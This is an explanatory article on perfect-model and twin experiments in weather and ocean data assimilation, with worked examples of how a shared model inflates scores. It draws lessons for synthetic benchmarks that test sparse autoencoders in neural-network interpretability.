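# Perfect-model experiments in weather and ocean science, and what they teach about synthetic interpretability benchmarks

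## Estimating what cannot be observed: weather states and network features

In a perfect-model experiment, scientists treat the output of a computer model as if it were the real atmosphere or ocean, then measure how well a method recovers that output from a limited set of simulated measurements. The forecast model that the method relies on is called "perfect" because it also produced the simulated world, so it has no faults relative to that world. Weather scientists have run these experiments since at least the 1980s to test methods of estimating the weather and to judge instruments not yet built, and they found that the results can mislead.

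Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks such as language models represent information internally, now test their tools in a similar way. They generate artificial data whose correct description they know and check whether a tool finds it. How far the weather scientists' experience applies to these tests depends on what each field's methods estimate and what they assume.

### Why nobody observes the whole atmosphere or ocean

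A forecast model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores several numbers for each cell, including temperature, wind, moisture and pressure. Together, those numbers at one moment are the state. In *Introduction to the principles and methods of data assimilation in the geosciences*, Bocquet and Farchi (2014) put the state of the global model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at about two billion numbers, and the observations used in one round of estimation at about 20 million, or one for every hundred unknowns.

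ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and passes about 60 million of them to its forecasting system after quality control, most from some 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. But satellites record radiation, so forecasters have to infer temperature and water vapour from patterns in the radiation that the air emitted or absorbed. A single reading can depend on a whole column of air, so it constrains a combination of many unknowns without determining any one of them.

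The ocean is even harder to observe. *Argo at a Crossroads*, by Dove, Forget and colleagues, explains that seawater blocks the electromagnetic signals satellites use, so satellites can measure little below the upper tens of metres. Most knowledge of the interior comes from Argo, an international fleet of drifting robotic floats that measure temperature and salinity, mostly in the top 2,000 metres. The floats have collected over three million profiles in 25 years, which is a lot for oceanography but still very few for an ocean that covers two-thirds of the planet. McLellan (2026), in *Ocean observing systems at risk*, cites a finding that observers collect 15 times fewer data points over sea than over land.

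Denser coverage would narrow the gap but not close it. A thermometer measures the air at one spot, while the model has one temperature for a whole grid cell, which is about 9 km across in ECMWF's current grid, so the two values can differ even if the thermometer is perfect. Specialists call this difference representativeness error and add it to the instrument's own error.

Many different states therefore fit the same observations. Mathematicians use the term "inverse problem" for inferring hidden causes from measurements that do not fully determine them. *Neural Incremental Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to add prior information about the state from physics or statistics.

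### How data assimilation fills the gaps

In weather forecasting, the prior information comes mainly from a forecast. A forecasting centre runs its model forward from its previous estimate of the state to get a complete first guess of the present state, called the background. It then corrects the background with new observations to produce the analysis, from which the next forecast starts. This combination of model and observations is called data assimilation. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) stresses the model's large role in carrying information from places with instruments to places without them. Forecasters long relied on this for the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere.

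The basic form of the correction takes two lines:

analysis = background + K (observation − H background)

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

The symbols stand for the following:

- **H**, the observation operator, converts a state into the readings that instruments would give in that state. For a thermometer it might interpolate between nearby grid cells. "H background" is therefore the set of readings that the background predicts.
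- The difference in brackets, observation minus prediction, is the **innovation**. It holds whatever the observations add to the forecast.
- **P** is a table (a matrix) of the background's expected errors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable's error, meaning the average squared error. The other entries are covariances, which record how far the errors in two variables tend to rise and fall together.
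- **R** is the same kind of table for the observation errors.
- **Hᵀ** is H with rows and columns exchanged, and the exponent −1 marks the matrix version of division.
- **K**, the gain, is the result: roughly, the background's uncertainty divided by the total uncertainty of background and observation.

With a single variable, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the background temperature is 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 22. H is 1 because the thermometer measures the variable itself. If both error variances are 1, then K = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The innovation is 2, so the analysis is 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 21. (Blayo (2025) does the same calculation with 19 and 21 degrees in *An introduction to data assimilation*.) If the background's error variance were three times the thermometer's, the gain would be 0.75 and the analysis 21.5. When the errors are independent, the analysis has a lower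 expected squared error than either the background or the reading, and half as much when their variances are equal.

The method can also correct temperatures in places that nobody measures. Suppose a neighbouring town has no thermometer and a background temperature of 15 degrees, again with an error variance of 1. The background errors in the two towns have a covariance of 0.8, so when the forecast is too cold in the first town, it is usually too cold in the second. The gain for the second town is then 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, and the analysis there rises to 15 + 0.4 × 2 = 15.8. The only measurement behind this correction comes from the first town's thermometer. The correction improves the estimate if the covariance is right, but if the two errors are in fact unrelated, the method has changed the second town's temperature for no reason, and the data would not reveal the mistake.

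Bocquet and Farchi show that this gain gives the smallest expected squared error among linear, unbiased estimates if H is linear, the errors average to zero, background errors are uncorrelated with observation errors, and P and R are correct. P has to be estimated, because it describes the distance between the background and the true state, which nobody knows. In their Gulf of Mexico study, *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019) run 20 forecasts side by side with different starting states, boundary conditions and winds, and use the spread among them to approximate P. They also widen the spread by 5 percent at every step, since so small a group of forecasts may understate the error. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the state that best balances closeness to the background against closeness to observations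 spread over a window of time. For a linear H and a single moment, this search gives the same answer as the formula above.

Machine learning has not replaced data assimilation. ECMWF's AI forecasting system, in operation since February 2025, starts from an analysis, as the physics-based model does (Dance, 2025). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations, but in September 2026 the announcement of ECMWF's *Annual Seminar 2026* (2026) still described data assimilation as the basis of all operational weather forecasting.

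### Checking an estimate when the answer is missing

A close match between an analysis and the observations that went into it is little evidence that the analysis is accurate. In the thermometer example, if the true temperature is 20.5 degrees, the analysis of 21 is off by half a degree. A forecaster who wrongly assumed the thermometer was flawless would set R to zero, get a gain of 1 and report 22, which matches the observation exactly but is off by 1.5 degrees.

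Independent observations would make a fairer test, but they are scarce. Yu and colleagues note that holding data back for checking leaves less for the assimilation itself. Operational centres already use nearly all the data they have. Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues observe in *Observing System Simulation Experiments* that the centres' analyses are often the best estimates of the atmosphere that exist, so there is often no better record to compare them with.

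Scientists get round this by making a truth of their own. Yu and colleagues give the recipe for a twin experiment in four steps:

1. Fix a truth. Researchers run a model and save its output, which from then on plays the part of the real ocean or atmosphere. Weather scientists call such a simulation a nature run.
2. Sample observations from it. In the Gulf of Mexico study these included sea surface height and temperature once a week at every fifth grid point, and vertical profiles of temperature and salinity. Yu and colleagues added random errors of a realistic size, typically 2 cm for height and 0.3 degrees for temperature.
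3. Assimilate the observations into a different model run. The method under test receives the noisy samples and never the saved truth.
4. Score the result against the truth, alongside a "free" run without assimilation, so that the difference between the two scores measures what the observations contributed.

The model in the first step may be the one the assimilation method uses, a reconfigured version of it, or a different model. A perfect-model experiment uses the same model for the first step and for assimilation.

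Step four makes these experiments attractive because researchers can compute the error everywhere, including in deep water that no float sampled. For this reason, *fdvar* (2026), which presents software for 4D-Var, separates two sets of scores. One set requires no truth, so it works for any assimilation, real or simulated. The other measures the distance between the analysis and the true trajectory, which researchers must first construct. According to Masutani and colleagues, the error given by the second kind of score is complete and exact only "within the simulated context". Applying it to the real atmosphere requires a further argument that the simulation resembles the atmosphere in the respects that matter to the method.

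### Activations, features and superposition

Interpretability has almost the opposite problem with measurement. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns each piece of the input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the activation. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number in it. But the individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves, so even a complete measurement doesn't show what the activation represents.

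What researchers want to recover are features, the variables that the network represents, such as whether a passage concerns a dog. Most of the tools in this area rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, credit to Park and colleagues (2024). According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. An activation is then a weighted sum:

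a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here a is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, each c is the strength of that feature on this input (zero if the feature is absent), and b is a constant offset.

A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than D features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions.

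The drawback of overlap is that different combinations of features can produce the same activation. Suppose three features have unit-length directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the directions sum to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is its direction, d₁. If all three are present, at strengths 2, 1 and 1, the activation is again d₁. No study of this activation could tell the two cases apart. A weather forecaster has the same problem when two states fit the same satellite readings. Both the forecaster and the interpretability researcher need something beyond the data to choose.

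### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds the assumption of sparsity, which is that only a few features are present on any one input. An SAE is a small network with two halves, and researchers train it on a large collection of activations from the network they want to understand.

The encoder turns an activation a into a longer list of numbers f:

f = σ(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

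Each entry of f is a latent. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. The standard version of the function σ replaces negative values with zero, so many latents can be exactly zero.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents:

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction, and the rebuilt activation â is a sum of these directions weighted by the latents, plus an offset. This has the same form as the equation of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the true ones.

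Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, on having many or large active latents. S is often the sum of the latents' absolute values. Some variants drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest latents on each input.

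In the three-spoke example, both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for the single feature and 4 for the combination of strengths 2, 1 and 1. An SAE with decoder directions along the three spokes would therefore have the lower loss with one active latent. One active latent is the right answer if the network represents few things at a time, but if all three features were present, the SAE would be wrong despite its perfect reconstruction and low penalty. The task is harder for a real SAE, which must learn the directions as well as the strengths. A latent may line up with a true feature, a blend of several, or none.

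### Why researchers generate activations

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Training shapes the network's internal representations without recording what they stand for, and even the number of features is unknown. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which they can compute without knowing the true features. One is reconstruction, which has the same weakness as judging a weather analysis by how well it matches its thermometer reading. Another is sparse probing, which measures how well a handful of latents predict a concept that people have labelled in the text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that scores in a leading collection of such tests vary substantially between training runs, enough to hide small differences between SAE designs. Proxy metrics also give little indication of why an SAE scores badly.

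So researchers generate the data themselves. They pick a direction for each feature, choose at random which features are present in each sample and how strongly, and add up the scaled directions. The SAE trains only on these sums. The researchers then compare its decoder directions with the ones they picked. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, nearly all work on new SAE designs includes an experiment like this. Their own benchmark scales it up to more than 16,000 features.

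A synthetic interpretability benchmark follows almost the same steps as a twin experiment. Both fix a truth, derive from it the data the method may see, run the method, and score its output against the truth. The methods being tested also both rely on assumptions to fill gaps in the data. Data assimilation infers a state from too few observations by assuming that a forecast model and a set of error covariances are about right. A sparse autoencoder infers features from activations by assuming that the features are sparse and add up linearly. In both cases, the assumptions select among answers that fit the data equally well, so an error in them can make the answer wrong without worsening the fit.

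A simulated truth can hide that error. If the assimilation model also generates the truth, the forecaster has a correct model, which no forecaster of the real weather has. Similarly, if a generator produces data by adding up sparse directions, the data fit the SAE's hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the linear representation hypothesis holds "by construction" in their data.

The synthetic benchmark arguably assumes more than a perfect-model experiment does. The sea at 1,000 metres has a temperature however well or badly anyone models it, and an oceanographer who doubts an estimate can in principle send down a float to check. It is still a hypothesis that language models contain features of the kind the benchmark assumes.

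## Identical, fraternal and nonidentical twins

Scientists classify twin experiments by how much the model behind the simulated truth has in common with the tested model, which makes the forecasts for the assimilation. Yu and colleagues give the definitions that oceanographers use:

- **Identical twin:** the same model plays both parts. The two runs differ only in their starting state or in outside influences, such as the winds that drive an ocean model.
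- **Fraternal twin:** both runs use the same type of model, but researchers configure it differently for each, for example by changing its resolution.
- **Nonidentical twin:** the two runs use different types of model.

These labels describe a pair of models, so one forecast model can be part of all three kinds of pair. In the slides *Observing System Simulation Experiments: an overview*, Privé and Errico compare forecasts by NASA's weather model GEOS-5 against three truths. A free run of GEOS-5 itself is an identical twin, a nature run from a special 7 km version of GEOS-5 is a fraternal twin, and a nature run from ECMWF's model is what they call a "non-twin".

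### Model error as a scale

A little algebra shows what is special about the identical twin. Let M(x) be the state that the truth model produces one step after the state x, and M′(x) the state that the tested model produces from the same x under the same outside influences. The tested model has to start from an estimate, x̂, so its forecast error is

M′(x̂) − M(x) = [M′(x̂) − M′(x)] + [M′(x) − M(x)]

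The first bracket is the error in the starting state, carried forward by the tested model. The second is model error, which remains even if the starting state is exact. Suppose a town's true evening temperature is 20 degrees and the estimate is 21. Overnight, the town cools by 4 degrees in the truth model, from 20 to 16, but by only 3 in the tested model, from 21 to 18. Of the 2 degrees of error, one comes from the starting state and one from the model.

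In an identical twin, M′ and M are the same, so the second bracket is zero for every state. Jastrow and Halem (1973), in *Simulation Studies and the Design of the First GARP Global Experiment*, pointed out that if researchers rerun the model and insert error-free data from the first run, the second run therefore repeats the first. With any other pair, the tested model drifts from the truth even after a perfect start.

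The same equation applies to forecasts of real weather, with nature in place of M, and there the second bracket is never zero. Atlas's *Observing System Forecast Experiments at the DAO* therefore describes the ideal pair as one whose models differ from each other about as much as a state-of-the-art model differs from the real atmosphere. Identical twins have zero difference. Fraternal and nonidentical twins can fall anywhere between zero and Atlas's ideal, or beyond it if the tested model is poor.

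### What a pair can share

Model error has several sources, and a pair of models may share some but not others. The two models may solve the same equations with the same numerical method, or run at the same resolution. They may use the same parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence or cloud formation. They may also receive the same forcing, the outside influences that a model takes as given, such as winds and river flow for an ocean model or sea surface temperature for many atmospheric models.

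The two sides can also share the observation formula, H, and the error statistics, which don't appear in the algebra above because they belong to the observations. Researchers who add random errors of 0.3 degrees to their simulated temperatures know to give the assimilation method that figure, whereas a forecaster has to estimate the size of the errors.

In their Gulf of Mexico study, Yu and colleagues tested the Regional Ocean Modelling System (ROMS) against a truth from ROMS and against a truth from a different model, the Hybrid Coordinate Ocean Model (HYCOM).

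| Component | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the truth | ROMS | HYCOM |
| Model under test | ROMS | ROMS |
| Resolution | 5 km for both | About 9 km for the truth, 5 km for the test |
| Conditions at the edge of the Gulf | From HYCOM for both, but 14 days apart | The test takes them from HYCOM, which is also the truth |
| Observation formula | Sampling at grid points | Sampling at grid points, with a correction for the models' different average sea levels |
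| Simulated observation errors | 2 cm for height, 0.3 degrees for temperature | The same |

The nonidentical twin had the more realistic model error, but its two runs had more in common at the edges of the Gulf than those of the identical twin. The ROMS run without assimilation also started from a HYCOM state, so it initially matched the truth. In the identical twin, Yu and colleagues deliberately introduced differences by shifting the boundary data and simplifying the winds. As a result, errors grew at similar rates in both experiments. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overall growth of error which kind of twin a study used, because differences in forcing and starting state can make up for missing model error.

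### Real-data experiments and predictability studies

Weather scientists often use simulated truths to judge observing systems, in what they call observing system simulation experiments (OSSEs). Observing system experiments (OSEs) use real data instead. Atlas (1997) distinguishes the two by purpose. OSEs assess existing observations, while OSSEs assess proposed ones and also evaluate assimilation methods. In a typical OSE, researchers assimilate the real observations, repeat the assimilation with one type of data withheld or added, and compare the forecasts. Because the data come from the real world, the test includes all of the model's real faults. But an OSE can't assess a satellite that hasn't been launched, and researchers don't have a complete record of the true state to score the results against.

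Predictability studies also use twins. Researchers start two forecasts from slightly different states and watch them diverge to learn how fast small errors grow. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Fraternal twin integrations* calls such forecasts identical twins if only their starting states differ and fraternal twins if they come from two different models. An ensemble extends the idea to many forecasts. These studies don't assimilate simulated observations, so they don't test whether a method can correct the errors.

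### How the distinction developed

Simulation experiments go back to the 1950s and 1960s. An influential one by Charney, Halem and Jastrow in 1969 asked whether a record of temperatures was enough to work out the winds. As Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, recount, the 1969 team generated 170 days of artificial weather with a model that had only two vertical levels. They then inserted its temperatures into a 60-day run and measured how far the winds moved towards the true ones. (Milton Halem is an author of both papers.)

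Meteorologists ran more such experiments as they planned the First GARP Global Experiment, a worldwide measuring campaign, and had to choose between instruments such as balloons and buoys. In a 1973 review of this work, Jastrow and Halem already named the use of one model for both parts as its most important weakness. They expected it to make errors unrealistically small.

Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, date the present method to the early 1980s. It requires a long nature run from the best available model, a different and usually coarser model for the assimilation, observations with realistic coverage and errors, and a comparison with OSEs. Masutani and colleagues explain that identical and fraternal twins still remained common for years because there were few good weather models to choose from. Later projects worked around the shortage by having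 one forecasting centre produce the nature run and another run the tests.

Oceanographers took up the question later. Halliwell, Srinivasan and colleagues (2012), in *Development and Calibration of a Rigorous Fraternal Twin Ocean OSSE System*, described ocean OSSEs as less advanced than atmospheric ones. They built their system from two configurations of the ocean model HYCOM, chosen to differ substantially so that they would mimic two separate models. They considered this acceptable only if the configurations differed from each other as much, and in the same ways, as current models differ from the real ocean. In 2019, Yu and colleagues found that identical twins were still more common in oceanography and published the field's first direct comparison of identical and nonidentical twins.

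Researchers have never fully agreed on these terms. In a 1986 review, Arnold and Dey recommended "fraternal twin" experiments, which use two different models that are still closer to each other than a forecast model is to the real atmosphere. Oceanographers use the same term for experiments with one model in two configurations. The experiment with HYCOM and ROMS is therefore nonidentical by the oceanographers' definition, but could be fraternal by Arnold and Dey's.

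Some authors don't report which kind they ran. In NOAA's *Identical Twin NR* (2007), a record of an email discussion among OSSE specialists, Michiko Masutani complains that a presentation didn't make clear that its results came from an identical twin. According to the record, the University of Maryland called identical twin experiments "perfect model OSSEs". Checking which two models an experiment used is more reliable than going by its label.

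### Cases the labels do not settle

The NOAA discussion defines an identical twin as one with the same model and the same resolution, so changing the resolution makes the pair fraternal. A simulated truth with finer resolution contains small features that the tested model can't represent, which restores some of the representativeness error that real observations have. Resolution can also alter a model's behaviour as much as its physics does. Jastrow and Halem describe a disagreement in 1971 between research groups that had simulated the same plan for measuring tropical winds, one using a model with two vertical levels and another using nine. When the first group repeated its work with nine levels, the results agreed, although the two models still treated radiation and moist convection quite differently. Jastrow and Halem thought there were too few comparisons to settle the matter.

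Running the tested model at low resolution is an easy way to create a difference, but Masutani and colleagues note that this means evaluating a future instrument with a forecasting system that will be obsolete by the time the instrument is in use.

Models from two centres can share a common ancestry, so separate institutions and separate code don't guarantee separate errors. Jastrow and Halem warned that even an experiment with two different models would probably be too favourable, because all the models of the time parameterised the physics in roughly the same way. If both models form clouds too readily, for example, the fault cancels in the second bracket of the equation, but it would not cancel against the real atmosphere. The OSSEs being planned in 2007 were to use an ECMWF nature run with other centres' forecast models. In the 2007 discussion, Erik Andersson of ECMWF said he thought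 all of them would count as fraternal by Arnold and Dey's definition.

Even when a twin experiment uses two different forecast models, it hides errors in the observation formula if the same formula is used to simulate the observations and to assimilate them. Suppose a satellite reads half a degree too high because of an effect that the formula leaves out. In real forecasting, air at 20 degrees gives a reading of 20.5, and the assimilation treats the extra half degree as warmth. In the simulation, air at 20 degrees gives a reading of 20, so the error never appears. Masutani and colleagues list the shared formula among the likely reasons why early experiments exaggerated the value of satellite temperature soundings, along with the assumption that the error statistics are perfectly known.

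Newer systems don't always share less code between simulation and assimilation. Hoffman and Atlas compare two generations of an OSSE system at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The older one used different radiation programs to simulate a proposed infrared sounder and to assimilate its data. The newer one uses versions of the same program for both, although its nature run is far more detailed.

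Many tests of machine-learning methods simplify the formula much further. Generative methods use a neural network to produce plausible weather maps that fit the data. According to *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026), most studies of these methods take their observations from 1 to 5 percent of the grid points, so H only picks entries from the list of true values. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a similar network of 500 grid points with added noise. The experiment keeps one realistic mismatch because it does not correct surface pressures for the tested model's smoother mountains.

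### A learned model tested on its own training data

Machine-learning weather models are the hardest case to classify. Developers train most of them on a reanalysis, a record of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running one assimilation system over decades of observations. They usually use ERA5, from ECMWF, and researchers who then want a simulated truth often choose ERA5 again.

For example, a recent study by Diggikar and colleagues repeated the 1969 temperature experiment with four learned models, using data from the reanalysis each model was trained on: ERA5 for FourCastNet V2, Aurora and GraphCast, and NASA's MERRA-2 for Prithvi WxC. Each model started from the reanalysis for 1 February 2023 and ran freely for 30 days in six-hour steps, long enough for its forecast to diverge from the actual weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers replaced only the model's temperatures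 with the reanalysis values at every step. They compared the resulting winds with those from a run without these replacements.

Averaged over all heights, the error in the east–west wind fell by 42 percent for Prithvi WxC, 39 percent for Aurora and 18 percent for FourCastNet V2. GraphCast improved less, and its winds near the equator got worse. Diggikar and colleagues take the improvements as evidence that the models have learned the physical links between temperature and wind.

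By the usual definitions these pairs are nonidentical, because ERA5 combines a physics-based model with real observations, and the neural networks contain none of that model's equations. A reanalysis is also a sequence of analyses rather than a single model run. Each analysis starts a new trajectory, so the sequence has small jumps that no freely running model would produce. Schlatter (2006) objects to using a reanalysis as truth for this reason in *Using a Nature Run as Truth Versus a Succession of Analyses*.

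But training brings the pair closer together. A learned weather model predicts a later reanalysis state from an earlier one, and training adjusts its parameters to shrink the difference between the prediction and the reanalysis. That difference is the second bracket in the equation above, with the reanalysis as the truth. Training therefore moves the model towards the identical end of the scale, though only relative to that reanalysis, and changing the architecture does not undo this. For learned models, the list of things a pair can share should also include training data.

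Networks trained on a reanalysis also inherit its mistakes. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* cites regional studies in which ERA5 deviates persistently from measured near-surface wind and rainfall. If a network has learned those deviations, they are scored as correct in a test against ERA5. Testing on a later year doesn't help much. GraphCast's training data ended in 2017, so it can't have memorised the weather of 2023, but the same assimilation system produced the data for both periods. Diggikar and colleagues designed a check that uses a different reanalysis to separate learned physics from familiarity with the training data. They report no results from it, so their percentages could reflect either.

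Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space*, ran a fuller experiment that included assimilation. Their method compresses the atmospheric state with a neural network, corrects the compressed version with observations, and passes the result to a learned forecast model, FengWu. They trained both networks on ERA5. For the simulated test, they also took the truth from ERA5, sampled it at the positions of real weather stations and balloons, and added random errors. They assimilated four sets of observations six hours apart, made a ten-day forecast, and repeated this for every day of 2017.

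Fan and colleagues then assimilated real station and balloon data. The analyses still improved the forecasts, but for some variables an accurate analysis deteriorated rapidly as soon as the forecast began, which had not happened in the simulation. They suggest that analyses based on real observations are inconsistent with the ERA5 data on which they trained FengWu, so the model has to adjust during its first few steps. That inconsistency could not arise in the simulation, which used ERA5 as the truth.

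Forecasters who use learned models daily face the same mismatch. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that these models usually start from operational analyses, which come from different assimilation systems than ERA5. Forecasting centres keep changing those systems, while a trained model still reflects the reanalysis it was trained on.

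## How shared structure distorts the verdict

As in the example of the two towns, an assimilation method corrects unmeasured quantities using links between variables, which it takes from its forecast model. If the same model also produces the truth, the links are correct and these corrections work as well as they can. Some of the model's links are wrong for the real ocean or atmosphere. A calculation with two variables shows how this affects the scores, and why it affects some instruments more than others.

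### An ocean with two temperatures

Suppose a forecast has an error s in the temperature at the sea surface and an error d in the temperature at depth. Both errors average zero, and s has a variance of 1. The two layers mix strongly in the forecast model, so the assimilation method assumes that a surface error reappears in full at depth, along with a small independent error r of variance 0.1:

d = s + r

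On this assumption, the variance of d is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

A satellite then measures the surface temperature perfectly, which reveals s. The method corrects the deep temperature by the same amount, leaving only r, with a variance of 0.1. A float then measures the deep temperature with an instrument error that also has a variance of 0.1. Because the two variances are equal, the gain is 0.5 and the remaining error variance halves to 0.05.

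In an identical-twin experiment, the assumption is true and these figures are correct. The satellite removes 91 percent of the variance of the deep error. The float removes only another 4.5 percentage points, so a planner who saw this result would have little reason to pay for floats.

Now suppose that the layers of the real ocean mix less than the model's do:

d = 0.6s + r

The variance of d is then 0.6² + 0.1 = 0.46. The method still corrects the deep temperature by all of s, which is too much and leaves an error of −0.4s + r, with variance 0.4² + 0.1 = 0.26. It also keeps a gain of 0.5 for the float, so the final error combines half of this remaining error with half of the instrument error. Its variance is 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.09.

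| Variance of the deep error | Identical twin | Weaker real link | What the method computes in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 1.1 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| After the satellite | 0.1 (down 91%) | 0.26 (down 43%) | 0.1 |
| After the satellite and the float | 0.05 (down 95%) | 0.09 (down 80%) | 0.05 |

The identical twin makes the satellite look twice as useful as it is and exaggerates the combined benefit of the two instruments. But it understates the contribution of the float, which in reality is 37 points, eight times as much as in the twin. These errors don't show up in the method's uncertainty estimate, because the method computes that estimate from the assumed link.

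Most of the float's extra value comes from repairing the satellite's overcorrection. If the method used the correct link of 0.6, the satellite would reduce the variance to 0.1 and the float would reduce it to 0.05, a gain of only 11 points. Direct measurements are therefore worth more when the model is wrong, which it never is in an identical-twin experiment.

The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the planner can afford only one instrument, and the float's error variance is 0.15. In the identical twin, the deep error variance is 0.10 with the satellite alone and 0.13 with the float alone, so the satellite ranks first. With the weaker link, it is 0.26 with the satellite and 0.12 with the float, so the float ranks first.

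The twin's score also doesn't depend on how wrong the model is. The satellite scores 91 percent whatever the real link is, because the experiment never uses it. If the real link were below 0.5, the satellite data would make the deep estimate worse. If there were no link, the data would raise the variance of the deep error from 0.1 to 1.1.

### Two truths for the Gulf of Mexico

The same pattern appears in Yu and colleagues' study, which uses a full ocean model. Their method estimates the relationships between variables from the spread of 20 ROMS runs. After each set of observations, it corrects the average of the runs with the full gain and each run's departure from that average with half the gain. With only 20 runs, some distant places appear correlated by chance, so the researchers also limited each observation's influence to a radius of 50 km.

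The Loop Current brings warm, salty water into the Gulf through the Yucatán Channel and sheds large eddies. The sea surface stands higher over this water, so satellite maps of surface height contain information about temperature and salinity far below. Using that information depends on links between surface height and the water below, which come from ROMS. These links are correct for a simulated truth that ROMS produced, but not necessarily for one from HYCOM.

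Yu and colleagues assimilated observations every week from 2 April to 3 September 2010, then let the model run for four more weeks without any. For each truth, they tried three sets of observations:

- Surface height and surface temperature, as satellites would measure them.
- The same, plus profiles at the dates and positions of a real survey. It had 472 temperature profiles, most of them no deeper than 400 m, but only 34 salinity profiles.
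- The satellite data plus a denser set of profiles, with both temperature and salinity down to 1,000 m across the central Gulf on 23 dates.

They scored each run by its average absolute error against the truth in water deeper than 300 m. The table gives the reduction in that error relative to a run without assimilation.

| Variable | Observations | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
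| Temperature | Satellite only | 45% | 29% |
| Temperature | With dense profiles | 50% | 33% |
| Salinity | Satellite only | 21% | 11% |
| Salinity | With dense profiles | 27% | 23% |
| Velocity | Satellite only | 46% | 25% |
| Velocity | With dense profiles | 46% | 26% |

The satellite data did much better in the identical twin than in the nonidentical one. This was also true for currents at a depth of 400 m, where the data reduced the average error for August by about 67 percent in the identical twin and 45 percent in the nonidentical one.

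The difference was clear near the site of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, between the open Gulf and the northern shelf. Assimilation improved the small eddies there remarkably in the identical twin but did not reproduce them satisfactorily in the nonidentical twin, although the satellite observations were just as widely spaced in both. Yu and colleagues explain that both runs in the identical twin had the same grid and the same formulas for small-scale processes, so once the observations had corrected the large currents, ROMS generated the right small eddies by itself.

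Dense profiles removed another 12 points of salinity error in the nonidentical twin, which used the HYCOM truth, but only 6 in the identical twin, which used the ROMS truth. Yu and colleagues conclude that an identical twin could lead planners to spend too little on instruments that measure below the surface. Their evidence is weaker for temperature, where the profiles removed another 4 points of error in the nonidentical twin and 5 in the identical one.

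The salinity percentages also need care because the two experiments started from different errors. Without assimilation, the average salinity error was 0.15 in the nonidentical twin and 0.093 in the identical one. Assimilating satellite data removed roughly 0.02 in both, so the percentage is higher in the identical twin mainly because its starting error was smaller. For temperature and velocity, the satellite data removed more error in the identical twin in absolute terms as well.

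None of this showed in how fast the runs diverged. Without assimilation, the error in surface height grew by 0.040 cm a day in the identical twin and 0.048 cm in the nonidentical one, compared with 0.042 cm between the model and real satellite data. By this measure the identical twin was more realistic, but the benefits of assimilation in the nonidentical twin closely resembled those Yu had found with real observations.

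The study covers one region in one season and uses one truth of each kind. The nonidentical truth came from a HYCOM system that assimilated real data, so that truth has some of the artificial jumps that Schlatter objected to in reanalyses. The bias runs in the same direction as in the two-variable example, but other seas and models could give quite different percentages.

### Forecasts with and without model error

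An ocean study of this kind tests how well a method estimates the present state. Weather forecasters care more about what happens afterwards, when the model runs without new observations. In *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, Privé and Errico (2013) ran five experiments, all with NASA's GEOS-5 as the forecast model, to separate forecast errors caused by a faulty model from those caused by a faulty starting state.

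| Experiment | Model behind the truth | Simulated observations |
|---|---|---|
| Control | ECMWF | Realistic network, with added errors |
| No added error | ECMWF | Same network, without added errors |
| Dense | ECMWF | Balloon soundings all over the globe, without added errors |
| Twin control | GEOS-5 | Realistic network, with added errors |
| Twin, no added error | GEOS-5 | Same network as the twin control, without added errors |

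The dense network in Privé and Errico's *Investigating sources of error in numerical weather prediction with an OSSE* has more than 80,000 soundings in every round of assimilation, far beyond anything a weather service could build. It was meant to get the starting state almost right while keeping the model's faults.

Privé and Errico compared forecasts by lead time. A gain of two days means, for example, that a four-day forecast is as accurate as the control's two-day forecast. The identical twins gained about two days over the control outside the tropics and more than three days in the tropics. A researcher who used only the identical twin would therefore report much better forecasts than the same system produces when its model has faults.

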